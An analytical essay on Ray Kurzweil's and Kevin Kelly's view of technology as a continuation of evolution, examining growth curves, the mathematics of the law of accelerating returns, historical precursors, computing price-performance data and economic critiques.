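# Technology as a Continuation of Evolution: The Views of Ray Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly

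## The claim and the people who made it

The techno-evolutionary view holds that technology continues the evolutionary process that produced life and minds. On this view, the rapid spread of information technology is the latest stage in a sequence that began with chemistry and continued through cells, nervous systems and human culture. The view's two best-known advocates are Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Kevin Kelly, an American writer and magazine editor.

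Kurzweil (born 1948) came to the idea through engineering. The author's note to *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, an article he wrote for Scientific American, credits teams under him with an early machine that read print aloud, the first software to recognize printed characters in any font, and the first music synthesizer that could pass for a grand piano. In *The Singularity*, a conversation on the website Edge, he said that most inventors fail because the market and the supporting technology are not ready when the product is, so he began to model trends in computing to get his timing right. The models later became the basis of a series of books that runs from *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) through *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

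Kelly (born 1952) had no such training. According to the *Biography* on his website, he left university after a year, spent most of the 1970s photographing remote parts of Asia, edited the Whole Earth Review from 1984 to 1990, then became founding executive editor of Wired, the technology magazine launched in 1993. According to his own summary, a main theme of *Out of Control* (1994) is that as machines and institutions grow more complex, people will have to make them more biological to manage them. *What Technology Wants* (2010) went further and offered a general theory of the technium, his word for all technologies as one interacting system.

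### The shared argument

Neither man sets out his case as a numbered proof, but both rely on the same five premises:

1. Technology evolves.
2. Technological evolution grew out of biological evolution.
3. The combined process accelerates.
4. It has a direction.
5. The direction is good on the whole.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil calls technological evolution "an outgrowth of–and a continuation of–biological evolution" and argues that it speeds up because each stage supplies better methods for making the next. He sees it moving toward more order, by which he means information that fits a purpose. In biology that purpose is survival, and in technology it is solving a problem. Kelly's *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (2007) traces the roots of technology further back, to the Big Bang, and says that technology, like life, moves toward greater complexity, diversity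 and density of energy.

They differ somewhat on the last premise. Kelly grants that inventions create about as many problems as they solve, but he is optimistic because technology adds choices. Mozart could not have become Mozart before someone invented the piano and the orchestra, and from this Kelly infers a moral obligation to increase the world's technology so that children born today can find the tools that suit them. Kurzweil is more guarded, at least in places. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, describes the coming transformation as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and warns that it will also amplify people's power to act on destructive inclinations. He still expects it to give humans control over their mortality.

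The effect of a criticism depends on which premise it attacks. If acceleration turned out to be an illusion, technology could still be a continuation of life, only a slower one. But if the process has no direction, it makes no sense to call its direction good. The four factual premises together also do not imply the fifth. Evolution produced malaria, for example, and a process can be ancient, natural, fast and directed and still be bad for the creatures it affects.

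### What "continues evolution" can mean

Evolution by natural selection requires variation, inheritance and selection. Variation means that individuals differ from one another. Inheritance means that offspring resemble their parents, because parents pass on genes. Selection means that some variants leave more offspring than others because they suit their surroundings better. Where all three are present, well-suited variants become more common over the generations without anyone planning it.

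People began to apply these terms to artifacts almost at once. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, quotes what may be the first published case, from the American botanist Asa Gray's 1860 review of Darwin. In Gray's example, variation occurs when an owner fits a new rig or rudder to an old boat. Selection occurs when users choose the best sort of boat for each purpose and other designs drop out. In time the original boat gives way to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. Boats cannot reproduce, so Gray had to make inheritance hypothetical, writing "If boats could engender". Shipwrights copy boats instead, using knowledge in somebody's head or on a drawing.

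Kelly saw the same gap. In *The Seventh Kingdom*, a 2006 post on his blog The Technium, he observed that a termite mound follows from the termite's genes, whereas no human gene holds the plan of a locomotive. He concluded that technology is the "phenotype of mind" (a phenotype is the body and behavior that genes build). He still held that technology shares life's long-run trends, including those from simple to complex and from generalist to specialist, so he did not count the difference in how designs are passed on as evidence against continuity.

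The claim that technology "continues" evolution can mean several things. It can mean that evolution caused technology, because natural selection made brains and brains made tools. Hardly anyone disputes this. It can mean that technology changes by the same mechanism, through variation, inheritance and selection. It can mean that technology extends the same trend, such as one toward complexity, whatever the mechanism. Or it can mean that technology preserves what creatures at earlier stages valued, such as their lives, their kin or conscious experience. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. The tempting mistake is to establish the causal claim, which is easy, and then assume the claim about values.

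The smartphone continues evolution in the causal sense, because evolved brains designed it. Its mechanism is only partly evolutionary. Manufacturers put out variants, buyers choose among them, and next year's models copy the ones that sold. But engineers also choose their variations deliberately, and they took the camera and the satellite receiver from unrelated product lines, as if a horse could borrow a bat's wings. Whether the phone continues evolution's trends depends on the trend. Its chips are vastly more complex than anything in a telephone of 1980, but it also absorbed the camera, the music player, the road map and the alarm clock, which runs against the move from generalist to specialist on Kelly's list. Whether it serves the values we inherited depends mostly on how people use it. A migrant worker who talks to her children on the phone every evening is using it to keep something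 her ancestors cared about. If the same phone keeps her scrolling until three in the morning, she loses sleep that they needed as much as she does.

### Four kinds of growth

The premise that the process accelerates needs precise terms, because people call almost any fast growth "exponential." Strictly, exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each unit of time. In double exponential growth, the rate also grows exponentially, for example with one doubling in the first period, two in the second and four in the third. A quantity that grows hyperbolically is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the time and T is a fixed date, so it grows without limit as t approaches T. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

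All four curves in the table start at 1. The hyperbolic curve's fixed date is time 5, and the S-curve's ceiling is 100.

| Time | Exponential: 2^t | Double exponential: 2^(2^t − 1) | Hyperbolic: 5/(5 − t) | S-curve: 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no finite value | 24.4 |
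| 10 | 1,024 | a number of 308 digits | none | 91.2 |

The double exponential column grows extremely large but stays finite. The hyperbolic column is still the smallest at time 4, but one step later it has no finite value. Up to time 3, the S-curve stays within about 7 percent of the exponential, so someone with only the early data would have trouble telling whether the process has a ceiling.

Only the hyperbolic curve contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. *The Six Epochs* uses y = 1/x to explain the word, but Kurzweil adds that the growth he predicts, though extreme, remains finite. He uses "the Singularity" to mean a period of change so fast that it will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their minds.

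Critics can miss this distinction. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to about twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, that the next such portion would take fourteen years, and that the one after that would take seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess keeps halving the interval until, at the fifteenth step, a twentieth century's worth of change takes roughly eight hours. He presents this as the absurdity of exponential growth. However, intervals that halve forever add up to 28 years, so change would become unlimited by a fixed date, which is characteristic of hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil's stated assumption was that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These keep shrinking, but more and more gradually, and their sum has no limit.

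Bess's better objection, which holds despite the slip, is that doubling in the physical world eventually stops. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, doubles many times in a tiny fraction of a second, until it has used up its fuel or blown it apart. Kurzweil agrees that any single method of computing will reach its limit, but he expects a new method to replace it each time.

### Earlier versions of the idea

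The comparison between machines and living things was already a century old when Kurzweil and Kelly were young. Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, made it in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, in June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he added a "mechanical kingdom" to the animal and vegetable ones. In his account, machines are selected for their usefulness to people, and the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Butler concluded that people were building their own successors and called for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to say how ironic he was being.

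Two years later Butler took the other side. In *Lucubratio Ebria*, published in the same newspaper, he rebuked "a previous correspondent" (himself) for treating machines as animals. He now argued that machines are extra limbs and "the mode of development by which human organism is most especially advancing". By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he had changed his mind again. There, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, people and machines evolve together, but the machines live on people as parasites. Butler drew three different conclusions from much the same Darwinian starting point, which ought to make anyone wary of inferring the premise about goodness from the premises about evolution.

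Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and paleontologist, proposed that evolution has a destination. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death, he described human thought as forming a layer around the Earth, the noosphere, and converging on a final unity that he called the Omega Point. Bess puts Kurzweil in this tradition, and the resemblance is strongest where Kurzweil foresees intelligence spreading from Earth to saturate the matter of the universe. Bess objects that nobody inside history can check a claim about where all of history is heading. This objection weakens any claim about destiny, but it applies less to a claim about a measured trend, which new data can contradict.

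In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that culture, which once depended on human bodies, would soon pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Culture would continue without human genes. Human DNA would be "out of a job", and humanity would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". By 1999 he was describing the robots of the 2040s as heirs who would share human goals and values. The takeover by itself gives no reason to believe this hopeful prediction.

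Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used an evolutionary analogy to argue that technology would bring a break with the past. He wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He predicted that machines of greater than human intelligence would bring a similar jump in speed, and that the human era would end soon afterward.

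### The view that machines interrupt evolution

People who hold that machines interrupt evolution seldom deny that evolution led to machines. They deny that machines continue its mechanism, its trend or its speed. Some point to the mechanism. Even Moravec called Darwinian evolution blind to the future, and contrasted it with people who can choose a goal and accept losses on the way to it. The physicist Freeman Dyson disputed the trend. In *Biological and Cultural Evolution*, an essay on Edge, he argued that culture replaced biology as the driving force of evolution about fifty thousand years ago, and shifted evolution from diversifying species to unifying them. If he was right, the break came long before computers. The essayist Jeannette Cooperman objects to the speed. Kelly calls the technium "evolution, accelerated", and Cooperman (2023), in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His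 Mind*, replies that the acceleration is the worry, because innovation outruns what human biology can absorb.

The most serious version concerns values, and it too is older than computers. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes at length a chapter from George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), whose narrator imagines that machines able to repair and reproduce themselves have driven humanity to extinction. The machines carry out operations as intricate as human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Technology on such a planet could still continue evolution in every sense except the one about values, because evolution would have led to it, the machines might vary and compete, and their complexity might keep rising.

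Kurzweil answers that civilization "will remain human" because people will merge with their machines and the new forms of intelligence will derive from human ones. But his definition of human is thin. In *The Six Epochs*, he distinguishes humans by an inborn drive to push past whatever limits their bodies and minds have at the time. Eliot's machines would come close to meeting this definition if they went on building and exploring.

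## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Many people have noticed that technology seems to be speeding up. The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's explanation for this and his reason for expecting it to continue. He set out the main version in a 2001 essay, restated it for Edge in 2004, and published corrected mathematics in 2005.

### Order, and tools that make better tools

Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, starts his argument from order, which he defines as information that fits a purpose. He distinguishes order from regularity and from the quantity of data. The sequence 010101 is regular, but anyone who has seen the first few digits can predict the rest, so the later digits carry no information. A recording of radiation levels from space carries information, but doubling its length does not make it fit any purpose better. Sometimes a better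 fit needs less information, as when one scientific theory replaces several. In his view, complexity usually rises with order but is not the same thing.

Order accumulates because each stage of evolution supplies methods that the next stage uses. DNA provided a way to record the results of evolutionary experiments, so later experiments could build on earlier ones. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but engineers now design chips on workstations that work out many of the details. Kurzweil also holds that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money into improving it, which makes the rate of exponential growth itself grow exponentially.

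Kurzweil offers no unit of order, however, and it is hard to see what one would be. A bacterium's genes fit survival and a spreadsheet program fits bookkeeping, but there is no common scale for comparing the two. His charts track the "returns" of evolution, such as the speed or cost-effectiveness of a process, and he assumes that order rises with them. His best-known figure has the same problem. He expects the twenty-first century to bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, but nobody has defined a year of progress. The arithmetic itself is reasonable, since a rate that doubles every ten years gives about 14,800 years over a century, and he also expects the doubling to speed up.

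Kurzweil's argument is stronger for technologies whose output people can count. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recounts that in 1990, biochemists who had spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. At a constant pace, the job would have taken ten thousand years. If the yearly output doubles each year, the first few years cover very little of the genome, but the total passes the whole genome shortly after year thirteen. The project did finish a little early.

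### From S-curves to a lasting exponential

The usual objection to such a trend is that it will reach a limit, as when rabbits on a new continent multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts this for any single paradigm, or method of solving a problem, which follows an S-curve. But as a method approaches its limit, investors have more reason to fund alternatives, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them smaller and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

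Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last of these. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Nanotube computers did not arrive on that schedule. Chip designers instead put thousands of simple processors on one piece of silicon and ran them in parallel. This could count as a new paradigm or as a late phase of the old one. Because the definition of a paradigm leaves this open, almost any continued progress can count as a paradigm shift.

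A series of S-curves also does not have to produce exponential growth. Suppose a new method arrives every ten years. The overall trend is exponential if the ceilings of successive methods are 10, 100 and 1,000, but linear if they are 10, 20 and 30. Sometimes the next method fails to take over. Jets replaced propellers on long air routes from the late 1950s. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but its two airlines retired it in 2003, and airliners today cruise at about the speed of the first jets. By Kurzweil's count, computing has moved to a new method four times, which is an impressive record for one technology but does not establish a law for all of them.

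Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts growth with S-curves, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve, and that the overall trend is no exception. He treats Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable, as the moment when an S-curve starts to fall away from the exponential. That would leave only about a factor of ten of growth. The S-curve tabulated earlier, for example, is about 7 percent below the exponential at time 3, and its ceiling is roughly thirteen times its value at that point. But the estimate requires the knee to be a real feature of the curve, and an exponential has no knee. The place where it seems to bend upward depends on the scale of the graph. Modis may be right that a ceiling exists, but he cannot use the knee to estimate its height.

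Kurzweil expects no early ceiling because he considers the resources behind evolutionary growth "relatively unbounded". He names two such resources. The first is accumulated order, which keeps increasing. The second is the "chaos" of the surroundings, which supplies new options through mutations and changing conditions in biology, and through human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He does not list energy, materials, money or trained people, though each has held back some technologies. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but wrote that the growth in his models would not approach those limits in this century.

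### The six epochs

Kurzweil fits the whole history of evolution, past and future, into six epochs. What distinguishes them is mainly where information resides.

| Epoch | Where the information is | What leads to the next epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atomic structures | DNA evolves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve |
| 3. Brains | Neural patterns | Technology evolves |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
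| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human technology that incorporates the methods of biology | Expanded, mostly nonbiological human intelligence spreads through the universe |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | – |

Kurzweil calls the link between epochs "indirection", meaning that evolution creates a capability in one epoch and uses it to produce the next. Genes built nervous systems, which can pick up and store information within a single lifetime. Humans added brains that could form abstract models of the world, and hands that could act on those models. To show how much faster later epochs move, he compares the growth of brains in the most advanced mammals, about a cubic inch every hundred thousand years, with the growth of computer capacity, which was doubling roughly every year. He admits that neither brain size nor computing capacity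 determines intelligence by itself. His milestone chart is meant to show the same acceleration across the whole sequence.

Kurzweil uses the word "evolution" in different senses across the epochs. Atoms and molecules in the first epoch do not leave offspring that vary, so natural selection does not act on them. Some arrangements are just more stable than others. Because the last two epochs are forecasts, the scheme contains three completed transitions, from chemistry to life, from life to brains and from brains to technology. Natural selection drove only the second from start to finish. The scheme is a good account of how information came to be stored in new places, but it is weak evidence for a general law of evolution.

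### The computing model

Computing is where Kurzweil had data, and for computing he wrote the law down as equations. V is the speed of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. The model has two assumptions:

V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V

C1 and C2 are constants. The upper equation makes computing speed proportional to knowledge. The lower one makes knowledge grow at a rate proportional to computing speed, because faster computers help engineers to learn more. Substituting the upper equation into the lower gives dW/dt = C1 × C2 × W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

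W = W0 × e^(C1 × C2 × t)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. V grows in the same way, and its doubling time, 0.693/(C1 × C2), never changes.

The doubling time in Kurzweil's data did change. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about once a year by 2000. To account for this he added N, the money that people spend on computation, and let it grow exponentially as well: N = C3 × e^(C4 × t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending multiplied by speed:

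dW/dt = C2 × N × V = C1 × C2 × C3 × e^(C4 × t) × W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the percentage growth rate of knowledge on the left and an exponential on the right. So the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the solution is

W = W0 × exp[(C1 × C2 × C3 / C4) × (e^(C4 × t) − 1)]

This has one exponential inside another, so it is a double exponential.

The 2001 essay gives a different solution. Kurzweil wrote the time-dependent part as (C3^(C6 × t))^(C7 × t) and called it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals C3^(C6 × C7 × t²), which is exp(k × t²) for some constant k. Its growth rate, 2 × k × t, rises by the same amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. If the growth rate went from 10 to 20 percent in one decade, it would reach 30 and then 40 percent over the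 next two decades under the printed formula, but 40 and then 80 percent under a double exponential. The printed formula would be correct if spending on computing rose by a fixed sum each year.

The algebra error mattered little, because Kurzweil based his forecasts on a curve fitted to the data, and that curve is a double exponential. He corrected the error in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book.

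In the appendix Kurzweil also considers what happens if knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W^a. If a = 1, the growth is an ordinary exponential. If a is greater than 1, W becomes infinite at a definite date. He rejects this outcome because finite matter and energy could hardly hold infinite knowledge. He instead proposes a network effect. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had suggested that the value of a network with n members grows as n². Kurzweil thinks n × log(n) more reasonable, since a network that doubles in size becomes more valuable to each member but not twice as valuable. Adding a term W × ln(W) to the growth equation gives a double exponential again. With Metcalfe's n², the equation would have had a true mathematical singularity.

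He does not consider values of a below 1. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its square root, it would increase roughly as t², and its percentage growth rate would fall every year, even though more knowledge would still produce new knowledge faster. So "each stage builds better tools for the next" is not enough to give exponential growth, which requires feedback of a particular strength. Kurzweil calls his assumption of simple proportionality conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects, but this reason concerns how useful inventions are once made and doesn't address how hard the next one is to make.

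### The fitted curve and actual hardware

With its constants simplified, Kurzweil's fitted curve is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power of zero, so the exponent of 10 is 6 − 11 = −5, which means a thousand dollars bought one calculation about every 28 hours. For 2000, the exponent of 10 is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4. The curve also implies a doubling time for every date.

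| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

The last row conflicts with Kurzweil's assurance about physical limits. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power around 2090. By 2100 it buys as much as more than 40,000 tonnes of matter could provide at Lloyd's limit. The curve must therefore flatten well before the end of the century, even if every paradigm shift goes as Kurzweil hopes.

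Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of one human brain in 2023. Checking this against real hardware requires specifying the numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number, because chips perform many more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones. The figures below for two consumer graphics cards use Nvidia's published peak rates and launch prices, $1,599 for the RTX 4090 and $1,999 for the RTX 5090, and exclude the cost of the rest of the computer. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil put Google's TPU v5e, a chip for AI work, at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar.

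| Hardware or forecast | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (October 2022) | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| RTX 4090 (October 2022) | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10^14 |
| TPU v5e (2023), Kurzweil's figure | 8-bit and 16-bit chip | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Fitted curve, 2023 | not stated | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| RTX 5090 (January 2025) | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| RTX 5090 (January 2025) | 8-bit | 4.2 × 10^14 |
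| Fitted curve, 2025 | not stated | 5 × 10^16 |

The hardware of 2023 fell short of Kurzweil's curve by a factor of about 25 at 8-bit precision and about 200 at 32-bit. He used constant dollars, and adjusting for inflation since 2000 would narrow these gaps by a little under half. The 8-bit comparison is fairer. Kurzweil said in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward assumed the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones, and today's neural networks run on low-precision numbers. The formula gives little support for dividing the curve by a hundred to forecast ordinary arithmetic, which would bring the 32-bit figure within a factor of about two. It has no step at the year 2000, and its value there, 2.5 billion, is close to what an ordinary one-gigahertz personal computer could do.

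The curve is so steep that even a large shortfall amounts to a short delay. It passes 4 × 10^14 in the middle of 2018, so at 8-bit precision the hardware of 2022 was about four years late. A forecast made in 2001 could have been much further off. The delay is growing, though, because the newer card is no faster per dollar of list price than the older one at either precision. The second exponential, the shortening of the doubling time itself, is missing. If computing had only kept doubling every 1.2 years, the curve's rate for 2000, $1,000 would have bought about 1.4 × 10^15 calculations per second by 2023, still more than it actually bought. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled about every two and a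 half years. Yet Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a set of essays reissued for his book's fifteenth anniversary, kept the old statement that price-performance doubles roughly every year.

Whether $1,000 bought a brain's worth of computing by 2023 depends even more on the estimate for the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that captures the details of every neuron and connection. He has since given a range of 10^14 to 10^16. Nvidia's RTX 2080 graphics card already exceeded the bottom of that range in 2018, at 8-bit precision, but the cards in the table would need to be more than twenty times faster to reach the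 top.

Kurzweil has always said that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity shift his dates by only a few years. That is true on his curve, which reaches even 10^19 calculations per second around 2031, eight or nine years after 10^16. But if performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a thousandfold error shifts the date by 25 years. He also says that a computer as fast as a brain would still need the right software to match its abilities.

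### How reliable Moore's law was

Moore's law is the best-known evidence for Kurzweil's view, but its meaning has changed over time. Ilkka Tuomi traced these changes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, estimated that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he revised the period to about two years and applied the law to the most complex chips on the market instead. By the 1980s people were quoting 18 months, and they later applied the law to processing power and then to processing power per dollar. Tuomi argued that the data supported none of these versions.

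His evidence clearly shows that the growth in transistor counts slowed. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Kurzweil could fairly reply that he never relied on transistor counts. He prefers speed per dollar, which also reflects improvements in the design of processors and whole computers.

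Tuomi miscalculated how quickly computer prices halved, and the corrected figures support Kurzweil. He cited estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues that the price of desktop computers, adjusted for quality, fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converted these into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, but those are the doubling times of prices that rise by the same percentages. The correct halving times are about 42, 20 and 16 months. The fall was therefore accelerating, as Kurzweil claimed, and by the late 1990s it was faster than the 18-month rule that Tuomi thought he had refuted.

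Using a different method, the economist Ariel Pakes estimated that quality-adjusted prices for personal computers fell by only 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, a rate at which they would take nearly four years to halve. Such estimates require economists to decide how much a faster processor or a larger memory is worth to a buyer, and that value changes as people find new uses for computers. Any smooth curve of computing per dollar, including Kurzweil's, involves similar choices.

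Tuomi also disputed Kurzweil's explanation. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge and computing power drive each other, and demand enters only through the spending term N, which simply grows. Tuomi pointed out that new outside markets had repeatedly rescued the chip industry: digital clocks and calculators, then larger computers, then the IBM PC, then the Web. When customers in 1984 wanted about a third of what they had predicted, prices collapsed and Intel cut a third of its workforce. He wrote that exponential growth in the real world "usually ends when it starts to matter", because an industry that makes up a few percent of the economy can no longer grow faster than the economy around it. Kurzweil would reply that changing markets are part of the "chaos" that evolution feeds on, but his equations have no term for the possibility that a new market fails to appear.

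Some people explain the regularity of Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which chipmakers set their production targets by the law and so make it come true. Mollick (2006) notes how widely scholars and journalists hold this view, and finds that the praise for the law does not fit its actual performance. If the explanation is right, the steady trend since the 1970s is evidence of good coordination within one industry, not of a force common to chips and living things. Kurzweil has a good answer, because his data go back to 1900, before anyone had such a target to meet. Early machines were few, though, and a line through 49 machines leaves a lot of room for irregular progress between the points.

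### Whether new ideas are getting harder to find

Kurzweil's equations depend most on the assumption that a given effort always adds the same percentage to what people already know. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) tested this by dividing the growth rate of several technologies by the number of researchers working on them, which was estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The density of transistors on chips had grown at a steady rate of about 35 percent a year since the early 1970s, but the research effort needed to sustain that growth had risen by a factor of 18. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by nearly 7 percent a year, halving about once a decade. The paper also found that research effort in the United States economy as a whole had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not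 risen.

In Kurzweil's equation, the percentage growth rate is proportional to N. If N stands for research effort, 18 times the effort should have produced 18 times the growth rate, but the rate stayed about the same. Engineers have become more productive in absolute numbers, since a chip engineer today adds vastly more transistors to the world than one did in 1971. But the equation describes percentage growth.

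One can put this into his model by letting each advance make the next one a little harder:

dW/dt = C × N × W^(1 − b)

When b is zero, this is Kurzweil's equation. When b is above zero and N grows exponentially at a rate n, growth eventually becomes an ordinary exponential with rate n/b. The double exponential disappears for any positive b, though this takes a long time if b is very small. For chips, annual growth of about 7 percent in effort and 35 percent in density implies a b of about 0.2. The equation with this b fits the recent hardware record better than the fitted curve does, because it predicts steady growth for as long as the industry can keep expanding its research, and slower growth after that.

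All of these measurements come from a time when the researchers counted in N were people. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent still. If machines do the research, effort can grow along with computing power. If N is proportional to W in the equation above, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W^(2 − b). When b is 0.2, the exponent is 1.8, and because this is above 1, the equation implies that W becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejected infinite growth on physical grounds, and something else, such as factories or time for experiments, would presumably run short first. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find still does not rule out a sharp acceleration once machines can replace researchers, but it does count against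 Kurzweil's claim that the acceleration was already under way in the twentieth century for reasons that apply to all evolution.

### Why cheaper computing need not speed up everything else

Even if computing followed Kurzweil's curve, the rest of life might not change as quickly. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (blogging as John Q, 2005) thought the appeal to Moore's law was the part of Kurzweil's book worth taking seriously, and asked how Moore's law would affect economic growth. He expanded the argument a week later in *Singularity draft review*.

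He argued that everything depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. If a 1 percent fall in price leads them to buy more than 1 percent more, the elasticity is above one and total spending on computing rises. If they buy less than 1 percent more, spending falls. When the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, computing becomes about a thousand times cheaper in twenty years. Spending on it would then roughly quadruple with an elasticity of 1.2, but shrink to roughly a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8.

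A sector adds to economic growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. If computing makes up 5 percent of the economy and improves by 70 percent a year, it adds about 3.5 percentage points to growth. At a share of 1 percent, the same improvement adds 0.7 points. So with an elasticity below one, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades. With an elasticity above one, digital methods take over one industry after another, and each industry starts to improve at the pace of computing. Quiggin's example was communications, where productivity grew by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then by about 70 percent a year from around 1990, at least for the kinds that could go digital. He called the situation a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to one would let the economy keep growing at its usual rate of about 3 percent.

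He suggested one reason why the elasticity might stay near one. In problems like weather forecasting, each further step in accuracy takes many times more computation than the last, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only steady improvement. He guessed that the elasticity was a little above one. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he did not rule out that information technology could spread through large parts of the economy and bring unprecedented growth.

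Quiggin's example of uneven progress was his own copy of Kurzweil's book, which took six weeks to arrive by post from the American publisher. His great-grandfather would have waited about as long for a book sent by steamship. Meanwhile, anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. A reader replied that a contract with a local publisher would have solved the problem, which is fair, but computers don't speed up contracts either.

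The same pattern appears inside computers. Robb Lutton, whose company sold image-processing software to printers, commented on John Q's first post that image processing had doubled in speed about once a decade, because memory and disks improved much more slowly than processors. Another reader cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow parts of a job limit the gain from speeding up the fast parts. If the part that takes 90 percent of a task's time becomes instantaneous, the whole task goes only ten times faster.

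Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil in the comments on John Q's review. He wrote that computing had grown exponentially for a hundred years across five kinds of hardware, so anyone who predicted a slowdown needed extraordinary evidence. Another commenter, abb1, replied that anyone who agrees the trend must end some day needs a reason to think it will last another thirty years. Emerson answered with Lloyd's calculation and with laboratory progress on nanotubes. Lloyd's limit shows that physics allows far more computing power, but physics also allows faster airliners, so the limit doesn't show that the trend will continue. Neither commenter addressed the elasticity, which depends on what people want computers to do.

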